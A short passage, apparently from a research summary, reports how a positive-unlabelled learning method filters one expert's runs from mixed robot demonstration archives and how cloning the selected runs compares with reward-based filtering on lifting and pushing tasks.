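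One lifting task had about 2,400 runs, 1,198 of them by an expert, so a starting set of 0.4% was about ten runs. The method found 200 of the expert's runs in the first round. By the fourth round it had found 1,194 and wrongly included nine others. Across all the data sets, it classified 99.6% of runs correctly, compared with 88% to 90% for two standard methods of positive-unlabelled learning.

Better filtering also improved the policy. On the real robot, cloning the whole lifting archive scored 0.31, while cloning the selected runs scored 0.65. Cloning only the 10% of runs with the highest rewards scored 0.32, so high reward was a poor criterion for choosing which runs to copy. But on an easier pushing task, cloning the half of the runs with the highest rewards scored 0.85, slightly above the new method's 0.83.

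In these experiments, "good" meant that a particular expert had produced the run. The filter therefore keeps that expert's mistakes and discards successful runs by other experts. For the lifting and pushing tasks, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues also chose the runs with the highest rewards as the starting set, so they needed a measure of success to begin. Without one, someone has to pick or record the first few good runs by hand.
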